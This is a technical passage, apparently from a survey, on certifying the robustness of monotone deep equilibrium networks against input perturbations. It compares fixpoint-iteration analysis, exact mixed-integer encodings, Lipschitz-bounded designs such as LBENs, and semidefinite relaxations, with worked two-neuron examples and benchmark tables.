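| 6 | 0.0189 | 0.0043 | 0.0146 |

Four steps are enough for a certificate, and the bound approaches the true minimum of 0.0154 as K grows.

Larger networks need many more steps. For the 87-neuron MNIST network with m = 20, the step-size limit of 0.0125 that Müller and colleagues give implies a contraction factor of about 0.935 at the best α. Shrinking the error a thousandfold would then take about 100 steps, or about 50 if their limit is half the true limit, as in the small example. The unrolled network would therefore have 50 to 100 layers, and with zonotopes each layer could add up to 87 new error terms. According to Müller and colleagues, the computation needed to pass a zonotope through L iterations with p neurons is on the order of L²p³.

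Layer-by-layer verification can also fail because its bounds are too loose. The error term shrinks as the number of unrolled solver iterations, K, grows, because the solver brings exact states closer together. But the verifier works with sets larger than the exact ones, and its bounds can widen with each layer. If they widen faster than the error term shrinks, no choice of K gives a certificate.

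### Kleene iteration

The standard way to analyze program loops with an unknown number of passes comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that replaces single program states with sets of states. The basic operation here is the abstract step, which applies one solver step to a whole set of states and returns a set that contains every possible result.

When the program reaches the "while" line, its state is either the starting state or the result of an earlier pass. The analysis has to cover both possibilities, so after every abstract step it forms a join: a set of the chosen shape, such as a box or a zonotope, that contains both the old set and the new one. With X for the perturbation ball, S for the current set of states and g# for the abstract step, the rule is

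S ← S ⊔ g#(X, S),

where ⊔ stands for the join. This procedure is called Kleene iteration, and it ends when another pass adds nothing to S. By induction, S then contains the state after every pass, however many there are.

For example, a one-neuron solver that repeats z ← 0.5z + 1 from z = 0 converges to the fixpoint 2. Kleene iteration with intervals gives [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on without end. The analysis can force termination by widening, which deliberately enlarges a set that keeps growing, for instance by moving its upper end to the next number on a fixed list or to infinity. If widening produces [0, 4], the next abstract step gives [1, 3], which lies inside [0, 4], so the analysis stops. Further passes can lower the upper end towards 2, but the lower end has to stay at 0 because the program visits that state.

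Only the stopping test distinguishes the fixpoint from the states leading to it. If the loop ends once a step would change z by at most 0.001, every z at the exit satisfies |1 − 0.5z| ≤ 0.001 and so lies within 0.002 of 2. An analysis that can derive this bound may discard all values outside it at the exit. Deriving the bound is easy with one neuron. In a larger network, the test measures the distance between two successive states that depend on each other and on the input through many ReLUs, and a set that describes only the current state does not determine which of its members pass. Müller and colleagues observe that without a precise treatment of the test, the result is often too loose to be useful.

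For the two-neuron monDEQ, an analysis that ignores the test cannot certify class 1, however small the ball. The set it computes contains the starting state z = 0, which gives an output of 0, and that does not count as class 1.

Müller and colleagues combined Kleene iteration with semantic unrolling, which analyses the first few passes separately, without joins, as long as one can show that the loop cannot have ended yet. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the state moves by 0.076 in the first pass and 0.039 in the second, far more than a typical stopping tolerance. They unrolled two passes and applied the method with zonotopes to the ball of radius 0.05. The output interval still contained zero, so the method could not certify the ball, even though every input in it belongs to class 1.

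This failure depends on the shape of zonotopes as well as on the intermediate states. From the second pass on, the exact outputs over the ball all stay above 0.015, so a join that added only the points between the visited states would have succeeded. But a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so one that encloses both an early set of states and a later set further along the path also includes states that no input reaches. The next abstract step then starts from this enlarged set. Müller and colleagues certified this ball with zonotopes by iterating without joins.

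### Certifying the solution instead of the path

All three adaptations follow the solver from its starting state. With a monDEQ there is no need to, because every input has exactly one fixpoint and the equation alone therefore determines the output. The claim to prove becomes:

for every x in the ball and every z with z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), the score gap at z is positive.

The fixpoint equation does not contain the solver's step size, starting state or number of passes, so a verifier's proof may use any set that contains all the equation's solutions, however the verifier found it. The calculation of the exact output range in the two-neuron example was such a proof, because it solved a linear system without running the fixpoint solver.

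Müller and colleagues, like earlier work on monDEQs, certify a claim about the network's exact fixpoint. Forward-backward and Peaceman-Rachford splitting both converge to this point, so the certificate holds for either method, and the verifier can use one even if the deployed network uses the other. The certificate does not cover the nearby value at which a program stops, so the difference between that value and the fixpoint needs its own bound.

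Without the monotone guarantee, the same claim can be too strong or trivially true. Both happen for the neuron with a weight of 2 and a score gap of z − 0.5. At x = −1, both 0 and 1 are solutions. Newton's method started from 2 returns 1, which has a positive gap, but the claim is false because it also covers 0, where the gap is negative. At x = 1, there is no solution, so the claim is trivially true, and a verifier could certify an input on which the solver never converges.

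In such cases a proof has to establish that the solver reaches a solution, and which one, so the solver's path matters again. According to *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, a network with several equilibria is not a function of its input without a rule for selecting one. The paper's method starts from a given solution and follows it as the input changes.

### Exact encodings

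When the claim is about solutions, a verifier can also try to decide it exactly. The fixpoint solves a linear complementarity problem in which, for every neuron i, zᵢ and the i-th entry of (I − W)z − (Ux + b) are nonnegative and at least one is zero. The verifier can therefore minimise the score gap over all x in the ball and all z that satisfy these constraints.

If the minimum is positive, the prediction is safe; otherwise, the minimising x is a counterexample. Verifiers for feedforward networks already use such complementarity constraints. *E-Globe* (2026) has one pair of complementary variables for each neuron whose sign is undecided, and *(DNN)^2* (2026) builds its relaxations on a similar encoding that it explicitly restricts to feedforward ReLU networks. The constraints themselves do not require W to be triangular, and *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models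 and Applications to Certification* gives an equivalent polynomial system for a whole monDEQ.

Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous and whole-number variables together, offers another encoding. Let a be a neuron's total input, with known bounds l ≤ a ≤ u. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gives linear constraints that are equivalent to z = ReLU(a):

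z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a − l(1 − t), z ≤ ut, with t equal to 0 or 1.

If t = 1, the constraints force z = a, and if t = 0, they force z = 0. For a monDEQ, a is the corresponding entry of Wz + Ux + b, which is linear in x and z, so the constraints remain linear.

The bounds l and u are harder to get than in a feedforward network, where they come from the preceding layers. In a monDEQ, the value of a depends on the fixpoint whose range the verifier must compute, so the verifier first needs a rough enclosure from another source. The inequality ‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₁ − z₀‖/(1 − ρ) provides one. In the two-neuron example with radius 0.05, it gives ‖z*‖ ≤ 0.175, which places the first neuron's input between −0.28 and 0.80 and the second's between −0.50 and 0.58.

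These bounds leave both signs open, so there are four cases:

- If the first neuron is inactive, the second can be at most 0.08. The first neuron's input is then at least 0.52, which contradicts its being inactive. This excludes two cases.
- If only the second neuron is inactive, its input is z₁ + x₂ − x₁, which is positive on the whole ball. This is a contradiction too.
- If both are active, the problem is linear and its minimum is 0.4/26, the exact answer.

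In principle, every ReLU monDEQ has an exact mixed-integer description on an ℓ∞ ball. z* is an affine function of x once the signs of all neurons are fixed, so the output is piecewise affine. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) states that any continuous piecewise affine function on a bounded polyhedron has such a description. Solving the mixed-integer problem to completion would give a complete verifier. This takes exponential time in the worst case, although good initial bounds can settle many signs in advance and help the search discard cases early.

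No mixed-integer or other complete verifier for monDEQs appears to have been published by early December 2026, so there is no record of how far one would scale. El Ghaoui et al. and *Semialgebraic Representation* start from exact encodings but solve only convex relaxations, which give bounds instead of exact answers. The closest method, from Zhang and Xu's *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), handles recurrent ReLU networks in a control loop. It computes exact sets of reachable states without unrolling, using hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the error terms can take only two values. To make it scale, Zhang and Xu also had to add a relaxation that limits the number of these binary terms and approximates the remaining undecided ReLUs.

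## Lipschitz bounds, computed afterwards or built in

An exact verifier may need exponential time to check a single image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes only one division per rival class once the network has computed its scores. The certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the scores to the change in the input that caused it. If this constant is small, an input whose top score is well above the others must be far from every input with a different prediction.

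### How far the fixpoint can move

For a monDEQ, the proof that the fixpoint is unique needs only a small change to give an upper bound on this constant. In that proof, z and z′ were two fixpoints for the same input. Now let them be the fixpoints for two inputs x and x′, again with d = z − z′. Subtracting the equations F(z) + g = 0 and F(z′) + g′ = 0 no longer removes the input:

(I − W)d + (g − g′) = U(x − x′).

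Multiply by dᵀ. The term dᵀ(g − g′) is still at least zero, so

m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀU(x − x′) ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖U‖₂ · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖U‖₂, the spectral norm, is the most that U can stretch a vector. Dividing by m‖d‖ gives

‖z − z′‖₂ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m) · ‖x − x′‖₂.

*Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) proves this bound by comparing the iterates of a splitting method for the two inputs. In an argument of this kind with forward-backward splitting, each step multiplies the distance between the two states by at most ρ = √(1 − 2αm + α²L²) and then adds at most α‖U‖₂‖x − x′‖. In the limit the distance is at most α/(1 − ρ) times ‖U‖₂‖x − x′‖, and α/(1 − ρ) approaches 1/m as α goes to zero.

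The readout is linear, so the step from fixpoint to certificate is short. Let v_j be the row of V that produces the score of class j. The gap between the correct class y and a rival j changes by (v_y − v_j)ᵀd, which is at most ‖v_y − v_j‖₂ · (‖U‖₂/m) · ‖x − x′‖₂. The prediction is therefore safe at every ℓ2 distance below

r = min over j ≠ y of gap_j · m / (‖v_y − v_j‖₂ · ‖U‖₂).

Many papers use a simpler and slightly looser formula, the smallest gap divided by √2 · L, where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, states it for any classifier. The formula includes √2 because subtracting one score from another can magnify a change in the vector by that factor. The criterion in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications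 to Certification* uses 2 instead because it has to hold in any norm.

In the two-neuron example, U stretches every vector by √2 and the readout (1, −1) has length √2. With the true margin of 5, the output's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 · √2/5 = 0.4. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.05 · √2 ≈ 0.0707, so the output changes by at most 0.0283 within it. The output at the centre is 1/26 ≈ 0.0385, so it stays at least 0.0102 throughout the ball, which certifies the ball. Kleene iteration failed on this ball. The designer's m = 4, which needs no eigenvalue computation, also certifies it, but narrowly, since the bound on the change rises to 0.0354.

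In the ℓ2 norm, the bound is almost exact here. It certifies a radius of 0.0962, and the nearest input with an output of zero is 0.0981 away.

### Why depth does not enter

For a feedforward network, the simplest bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix for a linear layer and 1 for ReLU. Twenty linear layers with a norm of 2 each give a bound of 2²⁰, over a million. The network's true constant equals this bound only if each linear layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next one stretches most, and no ReLU zeroes any of that signal in between.

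Ordinary networks can also be fragile. Brau and colleagues plot the score gap around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network. The gap is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

One might expect a DEQ, as a network of unlimited depth, to fare worst of all. Bounding K applications of f layer by layer gives

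‖U‖₂ · (1 + ‖W‖₂ + ‖W‖₂² + … + ‖W‖₂ᴷ⁻¹).

In the two-neuron example, ‖W‖₂ is √17, and after ten applications the sum in brackets exceeds 450,000. The monotone bound replaces this sum with 1/5. If ‖W‖₂ is below 1, the sum converges to 1/(1 − ‖W‖₂), and the monotone bound is never worse because the margin is at least 1 − ‖W‖₂.

Pabbaraju and colleagues found that their Lipschitz bounds were small compared with those for similar ordinary networks. They also bounded how much the output changes when the weights change. They used this to derive bounds on the error on unseen data, and these bounds do not grow with depth.

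### What the margin does and does not control

Training a monDEQ with a larger m need not make it more robust, even though m is in the denominator of the Lipschitz bound. A ReLU fixpoint solves a complementarity problem, and multiplying I − W, U and b by the same positive number c multiplies (I − W)z − (Ux + b) by c, which leaves the solution unchanged. The margin becomes cm and the norm of the input matrix becomes c‖U‖₂, so the bound is unchanged too. Every ReLU monDEQ with m = 1 therefore has a counterpart with m = 20 that computes the same function. A larger m makes the network smoother only if something in training stops U and the readout from growing to compensate. This may be part of why Winston and Kolter saw so little effect on accuracy from values of m between 0.01 and 1.

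Limiting the Lipschitz constant requires limiting the ratio ‖U‖₂/m. In *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) set m = 1 and normalise U so that ‖U‖₂ is at most 1. This makes the map from input to fixpoint 1-Lipschitz, so the fixpoint never moves further than the input does.

Without a built-in limit on the Lipschitz constant, the certificates on harder data are nearly worthless. Havens and colleagues read a certified accuracy of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.01, from a graph in the paper by Pabbaraju and colleagues. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

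### The price of a box

The bound is on ℓ2 distance, but many verification benchmarks use ℓ∞ balls. To certify an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the ℓ2 ball must contain its corners, which are √d · ε from the center in d dimensions. The factor √d is 1.4 for two inputs, 28 for an MNIST digit and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values).

The certificate must hold throughout the ℓ2 ball that encloses the ℓ∞ box, including for perturbations outside the box, such as a change of 28ε to a single pixel. At ε = 0.3, where Gowal and colleagues certified most MNIST images, the required ℓ2 radius is 8.4. The 1-Lipschitz monDEQ that Havens and colleagues trained on MNIST had a certified accuracy of 63.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036.

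The amount of slack introduced by the factor √d depends on the network. If the score gap responds equally strongly to every pixel, an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift the gap √d times as far as one with an ℓ2 budget of ε, so the factor is needed. If the gap responds to only one pixel, both attackers can shift it equally far, and the conversion shrinks the certified radius by √d unnecessarily. The two-neuron example lies between these cases, and its bound certifies ℓ∞ radii up to 0.068, while the prediction is safe up to 0.083.

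Some of the weakness also comes from the networks themselves. The experiments in *Semialgebraic Representation* suggest that monDEQs are much less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations than to ℓ2 perturbations. The paper avoids converting between norms by using semidefinite programming to estimate the Lipschitz constant directly in the desired norm. Training networks that contract in the ℓ∞ norm also avoids the conversion.

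### Choosing the bound before training

Dividing ‖U‖₂ by m treats the network's parts separately: it ignores how the directions that U excites line up with those that W damps and the readout picks up. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, give a condition on all three matrices together. The network has exactly one fixpoint per input and a Lipschitz constant of at most γ if there is a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

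2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)VᵀV − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means that all eigenvalues are positive.

The proof starts from a single neuron. The common activations have slopes between 0 and 1. If a neuron's total input changes by Δaᵢ, its output therefore changes by some dᵢ that has the same sign and is no larger, so dᵢ(Δaᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiply this by λᵢ, the neuron's entry in Λ, and add up over all neurons. With δ for the change in input, Δa is Wd + Uδ, and the sum becomes

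dᵀΛ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀΛUδ.

The matrix condition bounds twice the left-hand side from below, which gives

(1/γ)‖Vd‖² + (1/γ)‖UᵀΛd‖² ≤ 2(UᵀΛd)ᵀδ ≤ (1/γ)‖UᵀΛd‖² + γ‖δ‖².

The last step uses the inequality 2pᵀq ≤ ‖p‖²/γ + γ‖q‖². The term with UᵀΛd cancels, leaving ‖Vd‖ ≤ γ‖δ‖. This proves the claim, since Vd is the change in the scores.

For given weights, finding the Λ that proves the smallest γ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. In the two-neuron example, the smallest bound from Λ = λI is again 0.4. Setting the diagonal entries of Λ to about 0.784 for the first neuron and 1.177 for the second proves every γ above √104/26 ≈ 0.392. The output has exactly this slope where both neurons are active, so no smaller constant is possible.

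Leaving out the two terms with γ gives a condition for a unique fixpoint alone:

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for some positive diagonal Λ.

With Λ = I, this is the monotone constraint. Revay and colleagues compare the two conditions on matrices W whose first column is zero and whose second column is (w₁₂, w₂₂). The monotone constraint requires w₁₂² < 4(1 − w₂₂), while the new condition requires only w₂₂ < 1, which is also necessary for ReLU. The new condition also allows the two-layer network with a weight of 3 and a margin of −0.5, for example with Λ = diag(3, 1). As in that example, rescaling the neurons always turns a ReLU network that meets the new condition into a monotone one with the same function, but the optimiser can now use a large weight without first finding the right scale.

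A matrix inequality is awkward to maintain during training. According to Revay and colleagues, the projections or penalty terms that would enforce it become a bottleneck at around 100 neurons, and for feedforward networks an earlier method of this type made training almost fifty times slower. They instead build W from free matrices, as Winston and Kolter did:

W = I − Ψ( VᵀV/(2γ) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2γ) + AᵀA + κI + B − Bᵀ ).

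Here Ψ is diagonal with positive entries of the form e^s, and κ is a small positive constant. Substituting this W into the condition with Λ = Ψ⁻¹ leaves 2AᵀA + 2κI, whose eigenvalues are all positive. The designer picks γ, and an ordinary optimiser adjusts everything else. An epoch took 14.8 seconds with γ = 5, compared with 14.4 seconds for a plain monDEQ.

Revay and colleagues call the result a Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN). They trained several on MNIST and searched for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change. Any such ratio is a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant.

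| Network | Guaranteed constant | Largest ratio found | Test error | Error under attack, ℓ2 size up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ without constraint | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.8% |
| monDEQ | none chosen | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

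For γ of 1 or less, the search reached 86% to 93% of the guaranteed Lipschitz bound, so the bound is close to the true constant. The last column is weaker evidence because it comes from the fast gradient method, which takes one step where PGD takes many. A stronger attack might raise every figure in it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a convolutional LBEN with γ = 2 had a test error of 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for a monDEQ. For this LBEN, the search reached only 40% of the guaranteed bound.

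### Feedforward layers as equilibrium networks

Feedforward networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant developed in parallel, usually from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz. One such layer, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), computes

x⁺ = x − 2HT⁻¹ReLU(Hᵀx + b),

where H is a trained matrix and T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − HᵀH has no negative eigenvalue. Let two inputs differ by δ and the ReLU outputs by d. The squared distance between the two results is then

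‖δ‖² − 4dᵀT⁻¹Hᵀδ + 4dᵀT⁻¹HᵀHT⁻¹d ≤ ‖δ‖² − 4dᵀT⁻¹(Hᵀδ − d) ≤ ‖δ‖².

The final step is the same neuron-by-neuron inequality that Revay and colleagues use, with the entries of T⁻¹ as weights.

Havens and colleagues collect the ReLU outputs of all layers, together with a copy of the input, into one state vector. This turns the network into a fixpoint equation with a strictly triangular W, and the matrix condition holds with γ = 1 and a Λ made from the matrices T⁻¹. They similarly translate three other families of Lipschitz layers, as well as monDEQs, into LBENs, and give explicit formulas for the LBEN's free matrices in each case.

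The translation took some care because the condition of Revay and colleagues is strict. For a monDEQ with readout V = I, take Λ = I/‖U‖₂ and γ = ‖U‖₂/m. The left-hand side then works out to

(2/‖U‖₂)AᵀA + (1/γ)(I − UUᵀ/‖U‖₂²).

This matrix has no negative eigenvalue, but it can have a zero eigenvalue in a direction that A sends to zero and in which UUᵀ is largest. This choice would therefore fail a strict condition, and the straightforward way of writing a monDEQ as an LBEN can make the guaranteed Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large. Havens and colleagues prove that the non-strict condition is enough when the fixpoint is already known to be unique. For a monDEQ, their result gives another derivation of the bound ‖U‖₂/m.

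In practice, this lets one train a network in one form and continue in another. Havens and colleagues trained small SLL networks with four convolutional and two dense layers, rewrote them as LBENs with the same outputs and the same guarantee, and trained the LBENs for another 40 epochs. On MNIST they started from the 1-Lipschitz monDEQ instead. The certified accuracies are for ℓ2 balls, with the radius in units of the full pixel range.

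| Data and network | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-Lipschitz monDEQ | 88.6% | 88.6% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, LBEN from that monDEQ | 92.7% | 92.7% | 88.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from scratch | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
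| CIFAR-100, SLL | 39.8% | 28.8% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LBEN from SLL | 40.3% | 29.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the LBEN that started from random weights did far worse than the feedforward network, even though its form includes that network as a special case. Havens and colleagues attribute this to the starting point, because convolutional layers have useful assumptions about images built in and nobody yet knows how to build equivalent ones into an LBEN. The gain from rewriting is one to two points, but their table has no SLL network trained for 40 extra epochs, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the looser weights and how much from longer training.

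### The same inequality in a control loop

The method of weighting each neuron's inequality and summing the results comes from control theory, and has recently been applied there again. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) consider a network that reads a measurement y from a physical system, solves a fixpoint equation, and sends the output to the system's actuators. The risk in this setting is that the feedback loop between system and controller becomes unstable over time.

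Calafiore and El Ghaoui's certificate is again a matrix inequality with a positive diagonal matrix Λ for the neurons, but it has a second unknown, a positive definite matrix P used to measure how far the system's state x is from rest. If the inequality has a solution, xᵀPx shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every time step. For a given controller and decay rate, finding P and Λ is a semidefinite problem. Searching for the controller at the same time would make the problem nonconvex, so they train the controller first and retrain it if no certificate exists.

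To guarantee a unique fixpoint they use El Ghaoui and colleagues' eigenvalue condition on |W|, which the two-neuron example fails. Where it holds, it also gives a Lipschitz bound for each coordinate separately:

|z − z′| ≤ (I − |W|)⁻¹ |U| |y − y′|.

A bound of this form applies to an ℓ∞ ball directly, without the factor √d.

### Does a tight bound cost accuracy?

Revay and colleagues found that lowering γ from 5 to 0.2 quadrupled the test error on MNIST. Sato lost two to three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 by tightening a related bound, on how strongly f responds to its own state. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, describe the same problem in feedforward networks, where Lipschitz-bounded models often fail to fit even CIFAR-100, do much worse on ImageNet, and stop improving early as they get larger.

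In principle, the constraint excludes no classifier. For any division of the inputs into two classes, we can score each input by its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input changes this score by at most the distance moved, so the score is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign reproduces the division exactly. The score also gives the largest possible certificate at every input.

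A particular architecture may not be able to represent such a score. According to Brau and colleagues, stacks of norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value |x| without reducing its slope. But Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded closed region. The question is still open for functions that output a vector of scores.

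Much of the observed drop in accuracy comes from the training objective. Halving a network's readout halves its Lipschitz constant and every score gap, but leaves its predictions and certified radii unchanged. A small γ therefore doesn't ensure large certified radii, since a 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny score gaps. Losses for certified training address this by subtracting an offset, typically √2 · L · ε, from the correct class's score, so that the network has to achieve a margin large enough for a certificate at radius ε. Brau and colleagues note that adjusting the temperature, by which the loss divides all scores, can raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists this explicit control over the trade-off among the advantages of Lipschitz-bounded networks. A loose bound can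 even improve ordinary accuracy, as on MNIST, where the LBEN with γ = 5 made fewer errors than the unconstrained DEQ.

Model size and data account for another part. Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, largely because keeping weight matrices orthogonal took so much computation. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so a product of such matrices has a norm of exactly 1 and the layer-by-layer bound is much less loose than usual. Hu and colleagues update the matrices in a way that keeps them orthogonal, using at most five additional matrix multiplications per update, and replace convolutions with shifts of the image, which also preserve length. They trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-bounded models at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and it kept improving with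 size. More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

Equilibrium networks have not grown in the same way. Havens and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the largest feedforward models had better certified accuracy than theirs. They kept their networks small because each input requires its own fixpoint computation, and because rewriting a convolutional network as an LBEN turns 3 × 3 kernels into kernels the size of the whole image. The larger kernels kept them from using even Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For ℓ2 certificates on images, a Lipschitz-bounded feedforward network is currently the better choice.

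Certificates for both kinds of network depend on a correct Lipschitz constant, and some implementations have got it wrong. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and inflates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier, found exploitable errors in the reference code of an established method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A sound certificate for a monDEQ needs an upper bound on ‖U‖₂ and a lower bound on the margin. Gram iteration can supply the upper bound because it approaches the norm from above, and the parameterization of W supplies the lower bound up to rounding.

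## Semidefinite relaxations of the fixpoint equation

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, so the bound it gives on a small ball around one image can be far too loose. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Lasserre, Magron and Pauwels (2021) look for the worst score gap inside the ball, with the fixpoint equation as a constraint. This problem is not convex, so they replace it with a semidefinite program whose optimum bounds the true one.

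### ReLU as a quadratic equation

The relation z = ReLU(a) holds exactly when

z(z − a) = 0, z ≥ a, z ≥ 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = a, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. In a monDEQ, a is an entry of Wz + Ux + b, so the equation is quadratic in z and x, with terms such as zᵢzⱼ and zᵢxⱼ. A network with n neurons has no layers to unroll and becomes n quadratic equations and 2n linear inequalities, which are the earlier complementarity constraints in different notation.

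Quadratic inequalities also describe the perturbation ball. For a ball of radius ε around c, they are (xⱼ − cⱼ)² ≤ ε² for each coordinate j in the ℓ∞ norm, and ‖x − c‖² ≤ ε² in the ℓ2 norm. Sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities are called semialgebraic.

### Shor's relaxation

The quadratic equations make the problem hard, and Shor's relaxation replaces each product in them with its own variable. Let w = (1, x, z), where x is the input and z is the state, and let P = wwᵀ. The first row of P contains x and z, and the other rows contain every product of two of their coordinates. Each quadratic constraint on x and z is then linear in the entries of P.

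A matrix of the form wwᵀ has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Shor's relaxation drops the rank-one condition, which is not convex, and keeps the convex condition that P is positive semidefinite. Every input in the ball, together with its fixpoint, still gives a permitted P, so the smallest score gap over all permitted P is at most the true minimum. A positive result therefore certifies robustness, but a negative one may come from a P of higher rank that corresponds to no input.

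Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, used this relaxation for feedforward networks and explained it geometrically. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so the relaxation in effect turns each variable into a vector, whose dot product with a fixed unit vector e gives the variable's value. The equation z(z − a) = 0 then requires the vector z to be perpendicular to z − a, so z lies on a sphere with a as its diameter. The highest value z can take is therefore (a·e + ‖a‖)/2.

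If a is known to lie between l and u, the constraint (a − l)(a − u) ≤ 0 limits ‖a‖² to at most (l + u)(a·e) − lu. For l = −0.3, u = 0.7 and a·e = 0, z can be as high as 0.229. The straight-line upper bound used in linear relaxations gives 0.21, so for one neuron the semidefinite relaxation is slightly looser.

The semidefinite relaxation improves on the linear one when several neurons share inputs. In one of their examples, Raghunathan and colleagues maximise the sum of the outputs of the layer ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs range over [−1, 1], the true maximum is 2. The linear relaxation gives 3 because it bounds each neuron separately. The semidefinite relaxation treats x₁ and x₂ as vectors of length at most 1. The squared lengths of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then add up to 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖², which is at most 4, so the two vectors cannot both reach their maximum length of 2. The resulting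 bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41.

The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear one grows with network size. For random weights of ±1 with d inputs and m neurons, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound grows like md and the semidefinite bound at most like m√d + d√m. On a four-layer MNIST network trained against PGD attacks, the semidefinite relaxation failed to certify 18% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, while the linear relaxation certified none.

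### A certificate for two neurons

Solving a semidefinite program also produces multipliers, one for each constraint, which turn the bound into a proof that one can check by hand. For the two-neuron example with the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05, write r = (I − W)z − Ux. The lowest output, 0.4/26, occurs at x* = (0.15, 0.55), where the fixpoint is z* = (3.1/26, 2.7/26). With p = x − x* and q = z − z*, the following holds for all x and z:

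y − 0.4/26 = Q + (49/117)r₁ − (20/9)(z₁r₁ + z₂r₂) + (50/13)(0.05² − (x₁ − 0.2)²) + (10/13)(0.05² − (x₂ − 0.5)²),

where Q = (100/9)‖q‖² − (20/9)qᵀUp + (50/13)p₁² + (10/13)p₂².

For any input in the ball and its fixpoint, r₁ is at least 0, both products zᵢrᵢ are 0, and the last two terms are at least 0. Q is also at least 0, because qᵀUp is at most √2‖q‖‖p‖ and the squared terms in Q are large enough to offset it. So y is at least 0.4/26 on the whole ball, and this bound is the exact minimum. The same construction works for larger balls, so the relaxation certifies every radius below 1/12, the radius at which the prediction stops being safe, while the Lipschitz bound certifies radii only up to 0.068.

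The proof depends on the monotone constraint. The coefficient 100/9 comes from qᵀ(I − W)q = 5‖q‖² and is 20/9 times the monotonicity margin of 5. If the margin were negative, this term could be negative and Q might not stay above zero.

A numerical solver finds such multipliers only approximately, so the resulting Q may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, keep the bound valid for feedforward networks by adding to it the negative eigenvalue multiplied by an upper limit on ‖w‖². The argument does not involve layers, so it also applies to a monDEQ, given any enclosure of the fixpoint.

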